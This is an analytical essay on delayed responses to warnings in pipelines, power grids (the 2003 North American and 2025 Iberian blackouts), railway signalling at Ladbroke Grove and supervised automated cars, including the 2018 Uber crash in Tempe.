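Enbridge gave operators, shift leads and analysts more training on column separation and the ten-minute limit, and increased the operators' simulated emergencies from one a year to two. It introduced procedures for documenting shift handovers, added technical specialists to the control centre and installed more flow meters on Line 6B. It also prohibited operators and supervisors from overriding approved procedures. The Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration, the American regulator, cited 24 probable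 violations and proposed penalties of nearly $3.7 million. Eleven of these violations concerned the control centre's failure to follow procedures.

These changes directly address the lost history and the use of draft procedures. The analysts' new role is harder to judge. They are now allowed to tell the control room only whether an alarm is valid, which should stop them from proposing restarts. But a leak can still create the vapour that makes the software unreliable, and an analyst limited to two answers can't say that he doesn't know. A third answer, "unable to rule out a leak", that automatically triggered a shutdown would remove that problem.

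The National Energy Board, Canada's pipeline regulator, inspected the control centre in August and September 2012. The board (2013) reported large leaks from two other Enbridge pipelines since Marshall. Staff detected both leaks within a time the board considered acceptable, and the lines were shut down immediately. Inspectors also watched staff follow procedures in a simulated emergency. The board concluded that staff now had the tools to avoid repeating their earlier mistakes. It also urged Enbridge to shorten the time needed to tell a leak from column separation and to treat sudden ruptures differently from gradual leaks.

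This is encouraging but limited evidence. The board's summary doesn't include detection times for the two leaks or how often operators had stopped a sound pipeline under the ten-minute rule. The second figure matters because needless stops tempt staff to make exceptions. People are also likely to follow procedures when inspectors are in the room, and the inspection took place about two years after the accident, when everyone in the control centre would have remembered it. The rule had itself followed a major spill in 1991, and by 2010 operators were used to exceeding the ten-minute limit.

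## Power grid failures: the silent alarms of 2003 and the Iberian blackout of 2025

Unlike Enbridge's staff, who had plenty of alarms but explained them away, the operators at FirstEnergy, an electricity company in Ohio, had no alarms for most of the afternoon of 14 August 2003 because their alarm software had stalled. In the two hours after it stalled, they lost most of the main lines carrying power into Cleveland and Akron from the south, and by 16:13 much of the north-eastern United States and Ontario had no electricity. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) estimates that the blackout affected 50 million people and 61,800 megawatts (MW) of demand, and cost the United States between $4 billion and $10 billion.

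Before the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, by contrast, operators acted within minutes of the first sign of trouble. Their measures worked, but they also raised the grid's voltage, and soon afterwards the grid collapsed from high voltage.

### How FirstEnergy's alarms failed

FirstEnergy's control room relied on a computer system that collected measurements from the grid, displayed them and sounded an alarm when a line disconnected or a reading passed a limit. The last valid alarm came at 14:14. The alarm program then stalled while processing a single event, and new data piled up behind it until the storage overflowed. The rest of the system kept collecting correct measurements. The operators could still have monitored the grid by going through the screens one at a time, but they did not know they needed to.

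At 14:41 the server running the alarm program failed. A backup automatically took over its programs, including the stalled alarm program, and failed 13 minutes later. Each failure automatically paged the company's IT staff, who did not tell the operators. At 15:08 the IT staff restarted the first server. Its diagnostics showed every program running, so they believed they had fixed the problem. The alarm program was still frozen, but they did not ask the control room whether alarms were arriving. They learned of the alarm failure only at 15:42, when an operator told them.

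The control room showed signs of trouble. While both servers were down, screens that normally refreshed within three seconds could take as long as 59 seconds. Several chart recorders kept feeding out paper while their pens drew a flat line at the last valid reading. The Task Force found no indication that any operator noticed these signs.

MISO, the regional coordinator that oversaw FirstEnergy's grid, should also have caught the problem. Its software could predict which lines would overload if another one failed. That afternoon an analyst switched off the software's automatic five-minute runs to correct an error, forgot to switch them back on and went to lunch. Because of this and a second data error, the software was effectively out of service from 12:15 to 16:04. FirstEnergy could have run a similar analysis but did not.

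### What the telephone calls revealed

The Star–South Canton line tripped (disconnected automatically) at 14:27 and then reconnected itself. AEP, the neighbouring company that owned the other end, phoned FirstEnergy about it at 14:32, but FirstEnergy's operators had seen nothing. AEP called again at 15:19 with confirmation from its own substation, and the operator replied that he had no alarms and therefore saw no problem. A minute later AEP decided to treat some of its own evidence as a "fluke".

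The line was working again by then, so the call mattered mainly for what it implied about the alarms. Suppose an alarm system is down 1% of the time and catches 99% of line trips when it is working. If a trip is known to have occurred and no alarm has sounded, the system is either down (1%) or working and has missed the trip (99% × 1%, also about 1%), so the probability that it is down has risen from 1% to about 50%. A second confirmed trip without an alarm would raise it to 99%. FirstEnergy's operator treated the lack of an alarm as a reason to doubt AEP's report, but a report this well supported was strong evidence that the alarm system had failed. FirstEnergy's alarms had also failed before, and one employee later told investigators that this was not unusual.

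Staff at the Perry nuclear plant rang three times between 15:35 and 15:46 about voltage spikes, sounding more worried each time. One FirstEnergy operator concluded the trouble must be in local distribution or "somebody else's problem". At 15:42 another operator told the IT staff, "I think we've got something seriously sick." At 15:45 a tree-trimming crew reported seeing a tree cause a fault but named the wrong line, which the operator could see was still carrying power. As late as 15:56, after PJM, another regional coordinator, had warned of a severe overload on the Sammis–Star line, FirstEnergy's staff still believed the cause was outside their system.

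The operators rarely shared these reports with each other. One of them worked across the hall from the rest, and each kept a separate handwritten log. Someone who had heard all the calls would have had much stronger evidence of an emergency than someone who had heard one or two.

| Step | Time | Time since the first signal |
|---|---|---|
| AEP reports a trip that caused no alarm | 14:32 | 0 |
| FirstEnergy's operators hear of it | 14:32 | 0 |
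| An operator tells IT that the system is failing | 15:42 | 70 minutes |
| Sammis–Star trips, and the last chance to prevent the cascade passes | 16:05:57 | 94 minutes |
| FirstEnergy decides to cut demand | Never | |

The delay is measured from 14:32, when AEP first called, because the program that stalled at 14:14 gave the operators no signal. Virtually all the damage came after that call. As at Enbridge, the operators spent most of the time coming to believe the problem was real, but FirstEnergy's staff did not act decisively in the 24 minutes they had left. They sent people to substations and discussed restarting the whole computer system, but decided against it because they would have had even less information during the restart. They never declared an emergency.

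### Silence and proof of life

An alarm's silence is good evidence that all is well only if a fault would have set the alarm off. On an ordinary day, a fault usually would. Even if the detector in the first section were dead for a random 1% of the time, only about two of its roughly 99,000 silent hours would contain a fault, instead of one, so its silence would still be very reassuring. But alarm systems may be more likely to fail when the grid is in trouble, because they have the most to process then. FirstEnergy's alarm system stalled while handling an alarm.

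Routine alarms help operators notice when the alarm system has failed. If alarms arrive at random about once every ten minutes, a working system has only a 0.25% chance of staying silent for a given hour, so an operator who hears nothing for that long should investigate. If they arrive about once every two hours, that chance is 61%. Tuning alarms to sound less often, as hospitals do with their monitors, therefore makes a failed alarm system harder to notice.

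An alarm system can send a message, called a heartbeat, at fixed intervals to show that it is working, and a separate device can alert the operator if one fails to arrive. The operator can then take silence to mean that the system has checked the grid and found nothing wrong, and the heartbeat adds no false alarms about the grid. The Task Force points out that FirstEnergy's alarm system was not set up to report its own failure, although such systems can be.

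A heartbeat check has to test the function the operator depends on. FirstEnergy's servers reported their own failures, but only to the IT staff, and the diagnostics at 15:08 checked whether the alarm program was running, not whether it could raise an alarm. A better test would feed an artificial line trip into the data every five minutes and check that an alarm reached the operator's desk. This would have exposed the failure by about 14:20, about 45 minutes before the first of the three major line failures. The operators would then have known to check their screens by hand, and would have found AEP's call at 14:32 much harder to dismiss.

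### Why the damage came so late

Electricity flowing between two areas divides among all the lines that connect them. When one line trips, the others immediately pick up its load. The extra current heats the metal, which expands, so the lines sag. A line that sags into a tree short-circuits and trips, and its load moves to the remaining lines.

Suppose four identical lines carry 60 units each and can safely carry 100. If one trips, the other three carry 80 each, which is still safe but leaves less capacity to spare. If a second trips, the remaining two carry 120 each and begin to overheat. If a third trips, the last line has to carry 240. Customers have full power throughout the early failures because the grid loses its spare capacity first.

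| Time | What tripped | Load, as a share of emergency rating | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15:05:41 | Harding–Chamberlin | 44% | Tree |
| 15:32:03 | Hanna–Juniper | 88% | Tree |
| 15:41:35 | Star–South Canton | 93% | Tree |
| 15:39 to 16:09 | Sixteen smaller lines | Many well above their limits | Mostly sagging, plus a failed circuit breaker |
| 16:05:57 | Sammis–Star | More than 120% | Protective relay reacted to the overload as if it were a short circuit |

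The first three lines were all within their ratings. The Task Force blames trees that had grown into the space FirstEnergy should have kept clear, although extra load and less wind to cool the lines contributed to the sagging. Overloads followed when Hanna–Juniper tripped and more than 1,200 megavolt-amperes (the unit of line capacity) shifted to other lines, raising the load on Star–South Canton from an estimated 82% of its normal rating to 120%. After that line failed too, the smaller lines overheated, and one carried between 160% and 180% of its normal rating before it sagged into a tree at 16:05:55. Sammis–Star tripped two seconds later.

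Before the Sammis–Star line failed, other line failures had cut off roughly 600 MW of demand around Akron, about 1% of the demand eventually lost. The loss of Sammis–Star sent power surging through Ohio and Michigan, but the cascade sped up only after 16:08:59 and was complete about three minutes later. By 16:13 more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants had shut down. An operator who judged the emergency by the number of customers without power would have thought it minor for almost all the time he could still have contained it.

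A better measure is whether the grid could withstand the loss of one more line or power plant. American operators were already required to restore this margin within 30 minutes if a failure removed it. According to the Task Force's modelling, FirstEnergy's grid first lost the margin at 15:05, which set the deadline at 15:35. The Hanna–Juniper line tripped at 15:32. Even if FirstEnergy had known about the first failure and met the deadline, it might have acted too late to prevent the second, but it would have had a good chance of preventing the cascade.

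### The case for cutting customers off

The most reliable way to relieve the overloaded lines was load shedding, which means disconnecting some of the customers those lines served. The Task Force concluded that shedding 1,500 MW around Cleveland and Akron before the Sammis–Star line tripped would have prevented the blackout. That is 2.4% of the 61,800 MW that was eventually lost.

The amount of demand that had to be cut grew with every failure. In the four-line example, cutting 40 of the 240 units of demand is enough after the second trip, but 140 must be cut after the third. The Task Force's model showed a similar increase. Before 15:41, cutting 500 to 1,000 MW would probably have kept Sammis–Star in service, even if a tree had still tripped Star–South Canton. After 16:05:57, no amount of load shedding could have stopped the cascade.

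An operator needed little certainty to justify cutting power. If a needless cut loses 1,500 MW and a necessary one avoids a net loss of 60,300 MW, the stopping threshold is a 2.4% chance that the cut is necessary. This treats all lost power alike, although the cut could have been brief and some areas waited four days for power to return, so the true threshold was probably lower. However, the operators did not know that the blackout would reach 61,800 MW. If they had expected to lose only FirstEnergy's own demand of about 12,080 MW, the threshold would have been 12%. If they had expected to lose only the 600 MW around Akron, cutting 1,500 MW would never have been worthwhile.

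Operators also have less rational reasons to hesitate. A deliberate cut immediately harms identifiable people, and the operator is clearly responsible for it. If it works, no blackout happens and the cut looks needless. FirstEnergy's operators had the authority to disconnect customers, but they had never experienced a major disturbance and had no simulator training. Their emergency plans were mainly for electricity shortages, in which a company rotates outages between districts. They could also operate few of the circuit breakers for customer load remotely. Cutting 1,500 MW might have meant sending staff to switch off one district at a time, and it is unclear whether they could have done it in the 24 minutes after 15:42.

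A partial stop is a good response to doubt only if it takes effect in time and addresses the actual cause. AEP tried a milder remedy at 15:35, when it asked PJM to relieve the Star–South Canton line by cutting 350 MW of scheduled power transfers. Most such requests were for 25 to 50 MW, so the staff stopped to confirm why AEP needed so much, and the line tripped during that discussion. Such cuts usually take 30 to 60 minutes to have an effect, and the Task Force found that this one would hardly have reduced the overload anyway, because most of the power on the line was going to local customers.

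### What automatic load shedding does instead

With automatic load shedding, engineers decide in advance which customers to disconnect, and they set relays to cut them off if the grid's frequency or voltage stays below a limit for a fixed time. Operators don't have to notice the problem, believe it is real and get permission before the relays act. They also don't have to choose between a certain local outage and a possible regional one during the emergency.

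An automatic load-shedding scheme can stop only the emergencies that its chosen measurement detects. Frequency falls when generation can't meet demand. Ohio had enough generation but too few lines to deliver it, so voltage was the more useful sign. The Task Force estimated that the voltage at the Star substation was 91.7% of its nominal value before the third line failed and 90.8% before Sammis–Star tripped, against an appropriate minimum of 95%. A relay set at 92% would probably have acted about 20 minutes before the cascade. A higher setting would gain time, but would also cut people off on hot afternoons when the grid was in no danger. FirstEnergy had no automatic load shedding, although some other utilities used voltage-based schemes for similar conditions.

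Automatic action can also make a failure worse, as it did that day. During the cascade, relays disconnected many sound lines because they could not distinguish the high current and low voltage they measured from a short circuit. Each disconnection protected that line from damage but shifted its load onto other lines, which spread the blackout faster than any operator could respond. Elsewhere, automatic load shedding helped some areas that had separated from the rest of the grid balance supply and demand and keep their power.

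### Early action in Spain and Portugal

On 28 April 2025, Spain was generating about 70% of its electricity from wind and sun. At 12:03, power and voltage on the Iberian grid began to oscillate about 0.63 times a second. *Iberian blackout* (Bialek, 2026) attributes this to faulty controls at a solar plant. A second, slower oscillation followed at 12:19, of a familiar kind in which Iberia swings against eastern Europe. Such swings can break a grid apart if they grow, so the operators had good reason to act.

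The operators reconnected high-voltage lines, reduced exports to France, changed the control of the direct-current link between the two countries, and disconnected some shunt reactors, which lower the voltage. Bialek reports ten reconnected lines, and *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* (2026) reports 11. The measures followed a protocol that the Spanish and French grid operators had agreed in advance. According to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), the official investigation by the association of European grid operators, they damped the oscillations but also raised the voltage.

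The rise comes from reactive power, the part of the flow in an alternating-current grid that moves back and forth without delivering energy. Equipment that produces reactive power raises the local voltage, and equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage. A transmission line produces a nearly constant amount but absorbs an amount proportional to the square of the current. Suppose one line produces 60 units and absorbs 100, for a net absorption of 40. If an identical line shares the load, each carries half the current and absorbs only 25 units. The pair absorbs 50 and produces 120, for a net production of 70. Connecting lines therefore raises the grid's voltage as well as strengthening it against oscillations. Reducing exports also raises the voltage, because the lines carry less current.

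Researchers disagree somewhat about how well the measures worked. *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* reports that damping, which determines how fast an oscillation dies out, rose from near zero to about 6% for the first oscillation and 4% for the second. EPRI, an American electricity research institute, found damping close to zero during the oscillations and took this as a sign that the measures were relatively ineffective. The findings are compatible if EPRI took its readings before the measures had taken full effect. Both oscillations ended within about five minutes.

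By 12:32 the grid looked stable. Power Magazine reports that voltages had settled below 420 kilovolts, well within Spain's limit of 435. The grid then collapsed in less than a minute and a half.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltage begins to rise quickly |
| 12:32:57 | Plants near Granada disconnect, with a loss of 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 to 12:33:17 | Plants in several provinces disconnect, with a loss of 1,655 MW |
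| 12:33:19 | Iberia falls out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |

Many of the plants that disconnected had been absorbing reactive power. Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, note that the first group near Granada was absorbing 165 megavolt-amperes reactive when it disconnected. Its loss raised the voltage at other plants, whose protection then disconnected them. Each failure left less equipment to hold the voltage down, whereas the failures in Ohio had shifted load onto the surviving lines. The Spanish operators also had much less warning, with 57 seconds between the start of the fast voltage rise and the first large disconnection.

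Normal voltage readings were weaker evidence of safety than they appeared. Spain allowed up to 435 kV on its main grid, and according to Bayern Innovativ's *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage*, generators could disconnect at 435 or 440 kV. Some plants also measured the voltage on their own side of a transformer, where it could be closer to the limit than the operators' readings suggested. When the Granada group disconnected, the main grid there was at 417.9 kV, so an operator watching that figure would have had no alarm to respond to.

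Automatic load shedding did operate this time. As plants disconnected, the frequency fell, and relays in Spain and Portugal cut off customers as designed. But ENTSO-E found that load shedding could not stop a collapse caused by high voltage. Bialek explains that it raised the voltage further, because disconnecting customers reduced the load on the lines and removed equipment that absorbed reactive power. Load shedding could have prevented the blackout in Ohio, where the voltage was too low. The relays were set to respond to a shortage of generation, but in Spain that shortage was a result of the high voltage.

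### Acting on a partial diagnosis

ENTSO-E's investigation found many contributing causes and no single root cause. Besides the operators' measures, the causes included conventional power stations that gave too little help with voltage control and renewable plants whose reactive power did not respond to voltage. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, blames plants that did not provide the voltage control required of them. The company has an obvious interest in that conclusion, and in April 2026 the Spanish regulator opened an investigation into both Red Eléctrica and the power companies. But ENTSO-E's panel, led by experts from countries that the blackout did not affect, also found that some power stations had not met the requirements.

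The blackout does not show that the operators should have waited. Suppose an oscillation has a 10% chance of breaking up the grid if left alone, and that damping it cuts this to 1% but adds a 5% chance of a collapse from high voltage. The total risk falls from 10% to about 6%, so damping the oscillation is the right choice, even though it will sometimes cause a blackout. If damping added a 12% risk instead, leaving the oscillation alone would be better. One blackout is not enough to estimate the real probabilities, and the operators had to decide while the grid was still oscillating.

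The operators correctly recognized that the grid was oscillating and knew how to stop it, but they had no estimate of how much voltage margin each remedy would use up or how much the plants had left. That estimate belongs in the stopping threshold's *C*, the cost of acting. An operator who counts only the lost exports will set *C* too low and choose remedies that do more harm than expected. When two remedies can damp an oscillation, the one that doesn't affect voltage is better, and Bialek notes that some of the measures taken that day did not affect it.

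Early action also creates a new situation that somebody has to check. About ten minutes passed between the end of the second oscillation and the fast rise in voltage. Operators connected reactors in that period, which helped to steady the voltage, but at 12:32 only about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was in use. Staff had to switch in the rest by hand, which was too slow to help in the final minute. A rule could have required operators to restore the voltage margin as soon as the oscillations ended, even if nobody predicted the cascade, just as American rules gave operators 30 minutes to prepare for another failure.

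Faster human decisions would not have helped once the cascade began. Albustami and Taha cite the investigation's finding that manual control was too slow for the last 38 seconds, when only equipment that adjusts automatically could have limited the voltage. Red Eléctrica has since begun authorising renewable plants to provide voltage control, which Portugal already required of them.

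## Signallers and drivers who wait for the problem to correct itself

People supervising trains and automated cars can have as little time to act as operators had in the last minute of the Iberian blackout, and they often have a reason to wait, because someone or something else is supposed to correct the problem. A signaller who sees a train pass a red signal expects its driver to brake, and a driver who sees an obstacle ahead of an automated car expects the car to brake. They are usually right, but when they are wrong, they first find out when the train or car fails to brake, and by then it may be too late to intervene.

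### Twenty-one seconds at Ladbroke Grove

On the morning of 5 October 1999, a commuter train leaving London's Paddington station passed a red signal and collided with an incoming high-speed train at Ladbroke Grove, at a combined speed of 130 mph. Turner (2024), in *Ladbroke Grove 25 years was era defining event*, puts the toll at 31 deaths and more than 400 injuries.

A signaller in a control room at Slough was responsible for that stretch of track. Electrical circuits divide the track into sections and detect trains in each one, and an alarm sounds when a train enters a section without permission. Stanton and Baber (2008), in *Modelling of human alarm handling response times*, take the following times from Lord Cullen's public inquiry.

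| Time | Event | Seconds since the first alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 08:08:29 | Alarm as the commuter train enters the section beyond the red signal | 0 |
| 08:08:36 | Alarm as it enters the next section | 7 |
| About 08:08:47 | The signaller responds | 18 |
| 08:08:49 | Alarm as it enters a third section | 20 |
| 08:08:50 | The trains collide | 21 |

Cullen criticised the signaller for taking 18 seconds. Pressing a button to silence an alarm takes only three or four, but the signaller also had to find out what the alarm meant. His workstation had six screens, and every category of alarm made the same "tweet", so he had to search a list to identify each one. He then had to find the train on one of four track displays, work out whether another train was in danger, and decide whether to send a stop message, change a signal or move the points to divert a train. The rule book required him to "act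 immediately" but did not specify which of these actions to take.

### Two models of the signaller's response

Stanton and Baber estimated in two ways how long the response should have taken. For the first, they collected 13 studies of how people handle alarms in aviation, nuclear power and process control, none of them about railways. They divided the response into steps and took the shortest and longest time reported for each.

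| Step | Shortest | Longest |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the alarm | 1 s | 2 s |
| Acknowledge it | 1 s | 7 s |
| Make a first assessment | 2 s | 6 s |
| Investigate the cause | 6 s | 30 s |
| Correct the problem | 7 s | 45 s |
| Total | 17 s | 90 s |

Six of the 13 studies timed people until they had finished correcting the problem, and only one of those reported an average below the signaller's 18 seconds, at 17.1. Most of the reported times were between 20 and 60 seconds. The two totals differ by 73 seconds, and investigation and correction account for 62 of those, so people differ far more in how quickly they investigate and correct a problem than in how quickly they notice an alarm.

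The second model is a critical path analysis of the signaller's task, built from small actions with known durations, such as 0.3 seconds to hear a tone and 2.3 seconds to search a screen. Actions that use different senses or limbs can overlap, but nobody can look at two screens at once. The total time is therefore that of the longest chain of actions that must be done in sequence, which was about 19 seconds for changing the high-speed train's signal to red. Of the 30 actions in the model, 24 were looking or thinking and only four were manual. Stanton and Baber conclude that the signaller's response was "not just reasonable, but commendable".

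The second model supports that conclusion less than it seems to, because it includes a wait. After the modelled signaller has found the train and worked out that it has overrun, he watches it, goes back to the alarm list, reads a second message and finds the train again. These steps take about 3.6 seconds, and without them the total falls to about 15 seconds. The model therefore shows that 18 seconds is fast for someone who checks twice, but not that he should have checked twice. The first model doesn't show that either, since the people in those studies may also have paused to make sure.

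Three or four seconds may not have mattered. Stanton and Baber quote Cullen's concession that an earlier response "could not have prevented the crash". That is easy to accept for the signal, since a high-speed train needs a long distance to stop, but stopping the commuter train by radio might have been more promising. If that train was travelling at 50 mph and could brake at 1 metre per second squared, it would have had to start braking within about 10 seconds of the first alarm to stop short of the collision point. The modelled signaller needs 6.6 seconds to understand the overrun and 1.5 to speak a short message, which leaves less than two seconds for the message to get through and the driver to react. At 65 mph, half the trains' combined speed, braking would have had to start within 6.5 seconds, before the second alarm sounded.

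On these rough figures, a signaller who never hesitated might have stopped the train just in time, but one who waited for the second alarm had almost no chance. Stanton and Baber cite an earlier analysis that found no evidence that anyone sent the commuter train's driver an emergency stop message, although voice recordings suggest that someone asked for one. When Stanton and Baber modelled a signaller who sent the message before changing the signal, the total time rose to 24 seconds, ending three seconds after the collision.

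### Why waiting is usually rewarded

The signaller at Ladbroke Grove told the inquiry that in every other case he had dealt with, the train had stopped within the overlap, a stretch of track beyond the signal that allows for small overruns. So when the alarm sounded, he watched the screen and expected this train to stop too. The railway's design encourages the same habit in any signaller. Drivers sometimes misjudge their braking and set off the alarm by stopping a little late, then phone the signaller. The alarm also sounds when staff are shunting carriages, and occasionally because of quirks in the track circuits. According to Stanton and Baber, only about 1% of alarms require the signaller to do anything, and a signaller may never encounter a real runaway train.

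Suppose a signaller deals with two overruns a year and one in every 100 is a runaway. There is a 67% chance that every overrunning train in a 20-year career will stop by itself. Each time one does, acting at once would have delayed several trains for no apparent reason. Signallers therefore learn from experience to wait, even if waiting is the wrong policy.

Waiting for a second alarm can be a serious mistake even when a runaway is unlikely. Suppose a needless intervention costs £10,000 in delays, a collision costs £50 million, and a prompt response prevents one collision in ten. Acting then saves £5 million on average when the train is a runaway, so it is worthwhile if the probability of a runaway is above 0.2%. A 1% chance is five times that threshold. A second alarm would make a runaway much more likely, but the signaller should already have acted by then. Because the damage happens all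 at once, waiting uses up the fixed time available to prevent it.

A rule to act immediately is hard to follow if the signaller must still choose between three remedies after the alarm sounds. The railway could choose one in advance, such as a stop message to every train in the area, and accept that nearly all of these messages would be needless. It could also fit equipment that automatically brakes a train when it passes a red signal, so that stopping the train wouldn't depend on the signaller. Turner notes that Britain introduced mandatory safety measures for tracks and trains after the inquiry.

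### Drivers who watched the obstacle and still hit it

A driver supervising an automated car is in a similar position to the signaller, but is waiting for a machine to brake rather than a person. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018) describes three test-track experiments in which 106 drivers each supervised a car that steered and braked itself very reliably. After 30 minutes, the vehicle in front changed lane and revealed either a stationary car or a garbage bag in the road, and the driver had to intervene.

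Some drivers received reminders when they stopped supervising properly, and the reminders kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Some also received explicit instructions about what the car could not do and their responsibility to supervise it. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed while looking at the object. *How do we know the driver is in the loop*, a Volvo Cars presentation (Ljung Aust, 2020), also reports that 21 drivers crashed and 55 did not. With a sample of that size, the true rate could plausibly be from about 19% to 39%.

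The drivers on the test track had seen the obstacle but did not understand that they had to act, so they were not inattentive in the usual sense. An alarm or an eye-tracking camera can help a driver who has not seen the obstacle, but a system that checks only where drivers' eyes and hands are would have rated these drivers as good supervisors until the moment of impact. In terms of the steps of intervention delay, they had completed the notice step but were stuck at belief, because they did not believe that the car would do nothing.

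Half an hour of reliable driving gave them some reason for that expectation. But it was weak evidence about this event, because following another vehicle smoothly for 30 minutes does not show that a car can respond to a stationary object that appears when that vehicle moves away. The results may also exaggerate the danger on public roads. People on a test track may assume that the researchers will keep them safe, and some drivers may have judged that a garbage bag was not worth an emergency manoeuvre, though they would be less likely to think that about a stationary car.

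This expectation is dangerous because there is little time to intervene. Suppose a car travelling at 20 metres per second (45 mph) has an obstacle 60 metres ahead, and the automation normally brakes at 4 m/s². It needs 50 metres to stop, so it should start braking after half a second. A driver who brakes as hard as possible, at 8 m/s², needs 25 metres and must start within 1.75 seconds. For the first half-second, she can't tell from the lack of braking whether the automation has failed. She then has 1.25 seconds to notice that the car hasn't braked, move her foot and press the pedal.

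Braking later and harder is more comfortable when there are many false alarms, because some will clear before the car has to respond. But it also leaves the driver less time to discover that the car is not going to respond. If the automation normally brakes this way, at 6 m/s², the driver has only about 0.4 seconds.

*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a recent driving simulator study, points the same way. It compared people driving for themselves with people supervising, hands off the wheel, a car that steers and controls its own speed (Level 2 automation). In the three events where a hazard developed, supervising drivers made their first relevant manoeuvre significantly later and had less time left before a collision. Most people driving manually responded before the hazard had fully developed. There was no consistent difference in when people first looked at a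 hazard. The one significant difference, for a pedestrian who never stepped into the road, is a possible fluke according to the study, since drivers usually looked before anything distinguished that pedestrian from one who did.

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* concludes that designers should either build automation that does not depend on the driver or make sure the driver has no doubt that they must act. Reminders to watch the road do neither, although they still help with ordinary distraction. Practice might help more, because a driver who has felt the car fail to brake for a stationary object several times, in a safe place, has a better reason to expect it than one who has only read about it in a manual.

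### The Uber test car in Tempe

Designers can also program a machine to wait in case a problem goes away. On 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, it was dark but the street was lit, the road was dry, and the car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency.

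The full NTSB report gives the sequence in fractions of a second. The alert came at 0.2 seconds because of how Uber had designed the software.

| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.6 to 1.2 | Changes the classification, including to unknown object and bicyclist | Looking down |
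| 1.2 | Determines that a collision is imminent and holds back the brakes | Looks up at about 1 second |
| 0.2 | Alerts the operator and begins to slow gradually | |
| 0.02 | | Begins to steer |

The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph. It had approached at 45 mph and was slowing only because its route included a right turn at the next junction.

The software took 4.4 seconds to recognise the emergency after detecting the pedestrian, and most of that delay came from how it predicted paths. It combined an object's earlier positions with a typical goal for that type of object, but stopped using those positions when it changed the object's classification. An object newly classified as a bicycle in a traffic lane could be assigned the goal of travelling along the lane, even if it had been moving across it. The software treated an unknown object as stationary, and so as harmless unless it was already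 in the car's path. It could have predicted that the pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk only if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian.

Page's running total resets only when the evidence so far favours a healthy system. Uber's software in effect reset whenever its classification of the pedestrian changed, even though the positions it had already recorded were still evidence of where the pedestrian was going. Information was lost a little like it was in the missing shift handover at Enbridge. Uber has since changed the software to keep the earlier positions after a reclassification.

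### What the one-second wait cost

Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or changing the braking faster than 5 m/s³ (the jerk limit, which keeps the brakes from coming on too abruptly). It then suppressed braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and calculated another path. Uber told the NTSB it added this delay because of concerns about false alarms, which could make the car brake or swerve violently.

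After the second was up, the software braked up to its limits if that would avoid the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually. It was not designed to brake as hard as it could just to make a collision less severe.

The NTSB's figures allow a rough estimate of how much difference braking during that second could have made. Suppose the car was travelling at 42 mph, halfway between its approach and impact speeds, when the software recognised the emergency. It would have been about 71 feet from the pedestrian, and would have covered about 60 of those feet during the second when the software suppressed braking. The table shows the estimated impact speed for three kinds of braking. The first uses the police estimate that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, where 1 g is the acceleration due to gravity.

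| Braking | Begins 1.2 seconds before impact | Begins 0.2 seconds before impact |
|---|---|---|
| The car's full capability | Stops about 7 feet short | 35 mph |
| The software's 7 m/s² limit, reached immediately | 16 mph | 36 mph |
| The same limit, reached gradually under the jerk limit | 33 mph | 39 mph |

The first row is slightly optimistic, since real brakes take a moment to work. With a lag of a quarter of a second, the vehicle would have hit the pedestrian at about 15 mph instead of stopping. Even so, full braking without the wait would probably have saved the pedestrian's life or at least made the collision far less severe.

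The wait mattered much less on its own. If Uber had removed only the one-second wait and kept the software's other braking limits, the car would still have hit her at about 33 mph. The jerk limit alone accounts for the difference between 16 and 33 mph in the middle column, because under it the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach full braking and had only 1.2. Each restriction reduced needless harsh braking, but together they left the software unable to do anything useful in an emergency that it recognised late.

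If the car had started braking 5.6 seconds before impact, when it was roughly 350 feet away, it could have stopped with about a quarter of the software's maximum braking. Slowing down was justified even before the software had identified the object. Braking at 1 m/s² from first detection would have reduced the speed to about 34 mph by the time the software detected the emergency. The car would then have been about 100 feet away, with just enough room to stop within both limits if the software had not delayed braking for another second. Slowing down early would have been a partial stop, like diverting the chlorinated water into a holding tank.

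### The operator who was not looking

The operator's delay had a different cause from the machine's. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about five seconds, nearly all the time since the software had first detected the pedestrian. She had not seen that the car needed to brake, so she was not waiting for it to do so. The NTSB attributes her inattention to automation complacency, people's tendency to stop watching a system that rarely fails. It found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its severity.

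Uber's procedures made it easy for her to stop watching. The company had at first put two operators in each car, but it removed the second and rarely reviewed the videos that would have shown whether the remaining one was watching. It had also switched off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking during tests without fully replacing them. Uber's design relied on her to act during the second when the software suppressed the brakes, but the software gave her no alert when that second began, so the wait looked like normal driving to anyone watching only the software.

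An alert 1.2 seconds before the crash would have come too late for most people to do much. An alert when the software first failed to classify an object consistently would have given the driver more than four seconds, but it would also have sounded very often. Uber would then have had to decide which alerts its drivers should hear, as hospitals do with nurses' alarms.

The test-track experiments raise a doubt about the NTSB's finding. An attentive operator would probably have had enough time, but 28% of the drivers in those experiments were attentive and crashed anyway. Uber also expected its operators to intervene only when a collision was imminent, not merely because the software had made an error or misclassified something. An operator who followed that instruction would have watched the pedestrian and given the car some time to respond. Preventing distraction would therefore have made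 the crash less likely, but the instruction to wait would still have conflicted with the car's design, which relied on the operator to act first.

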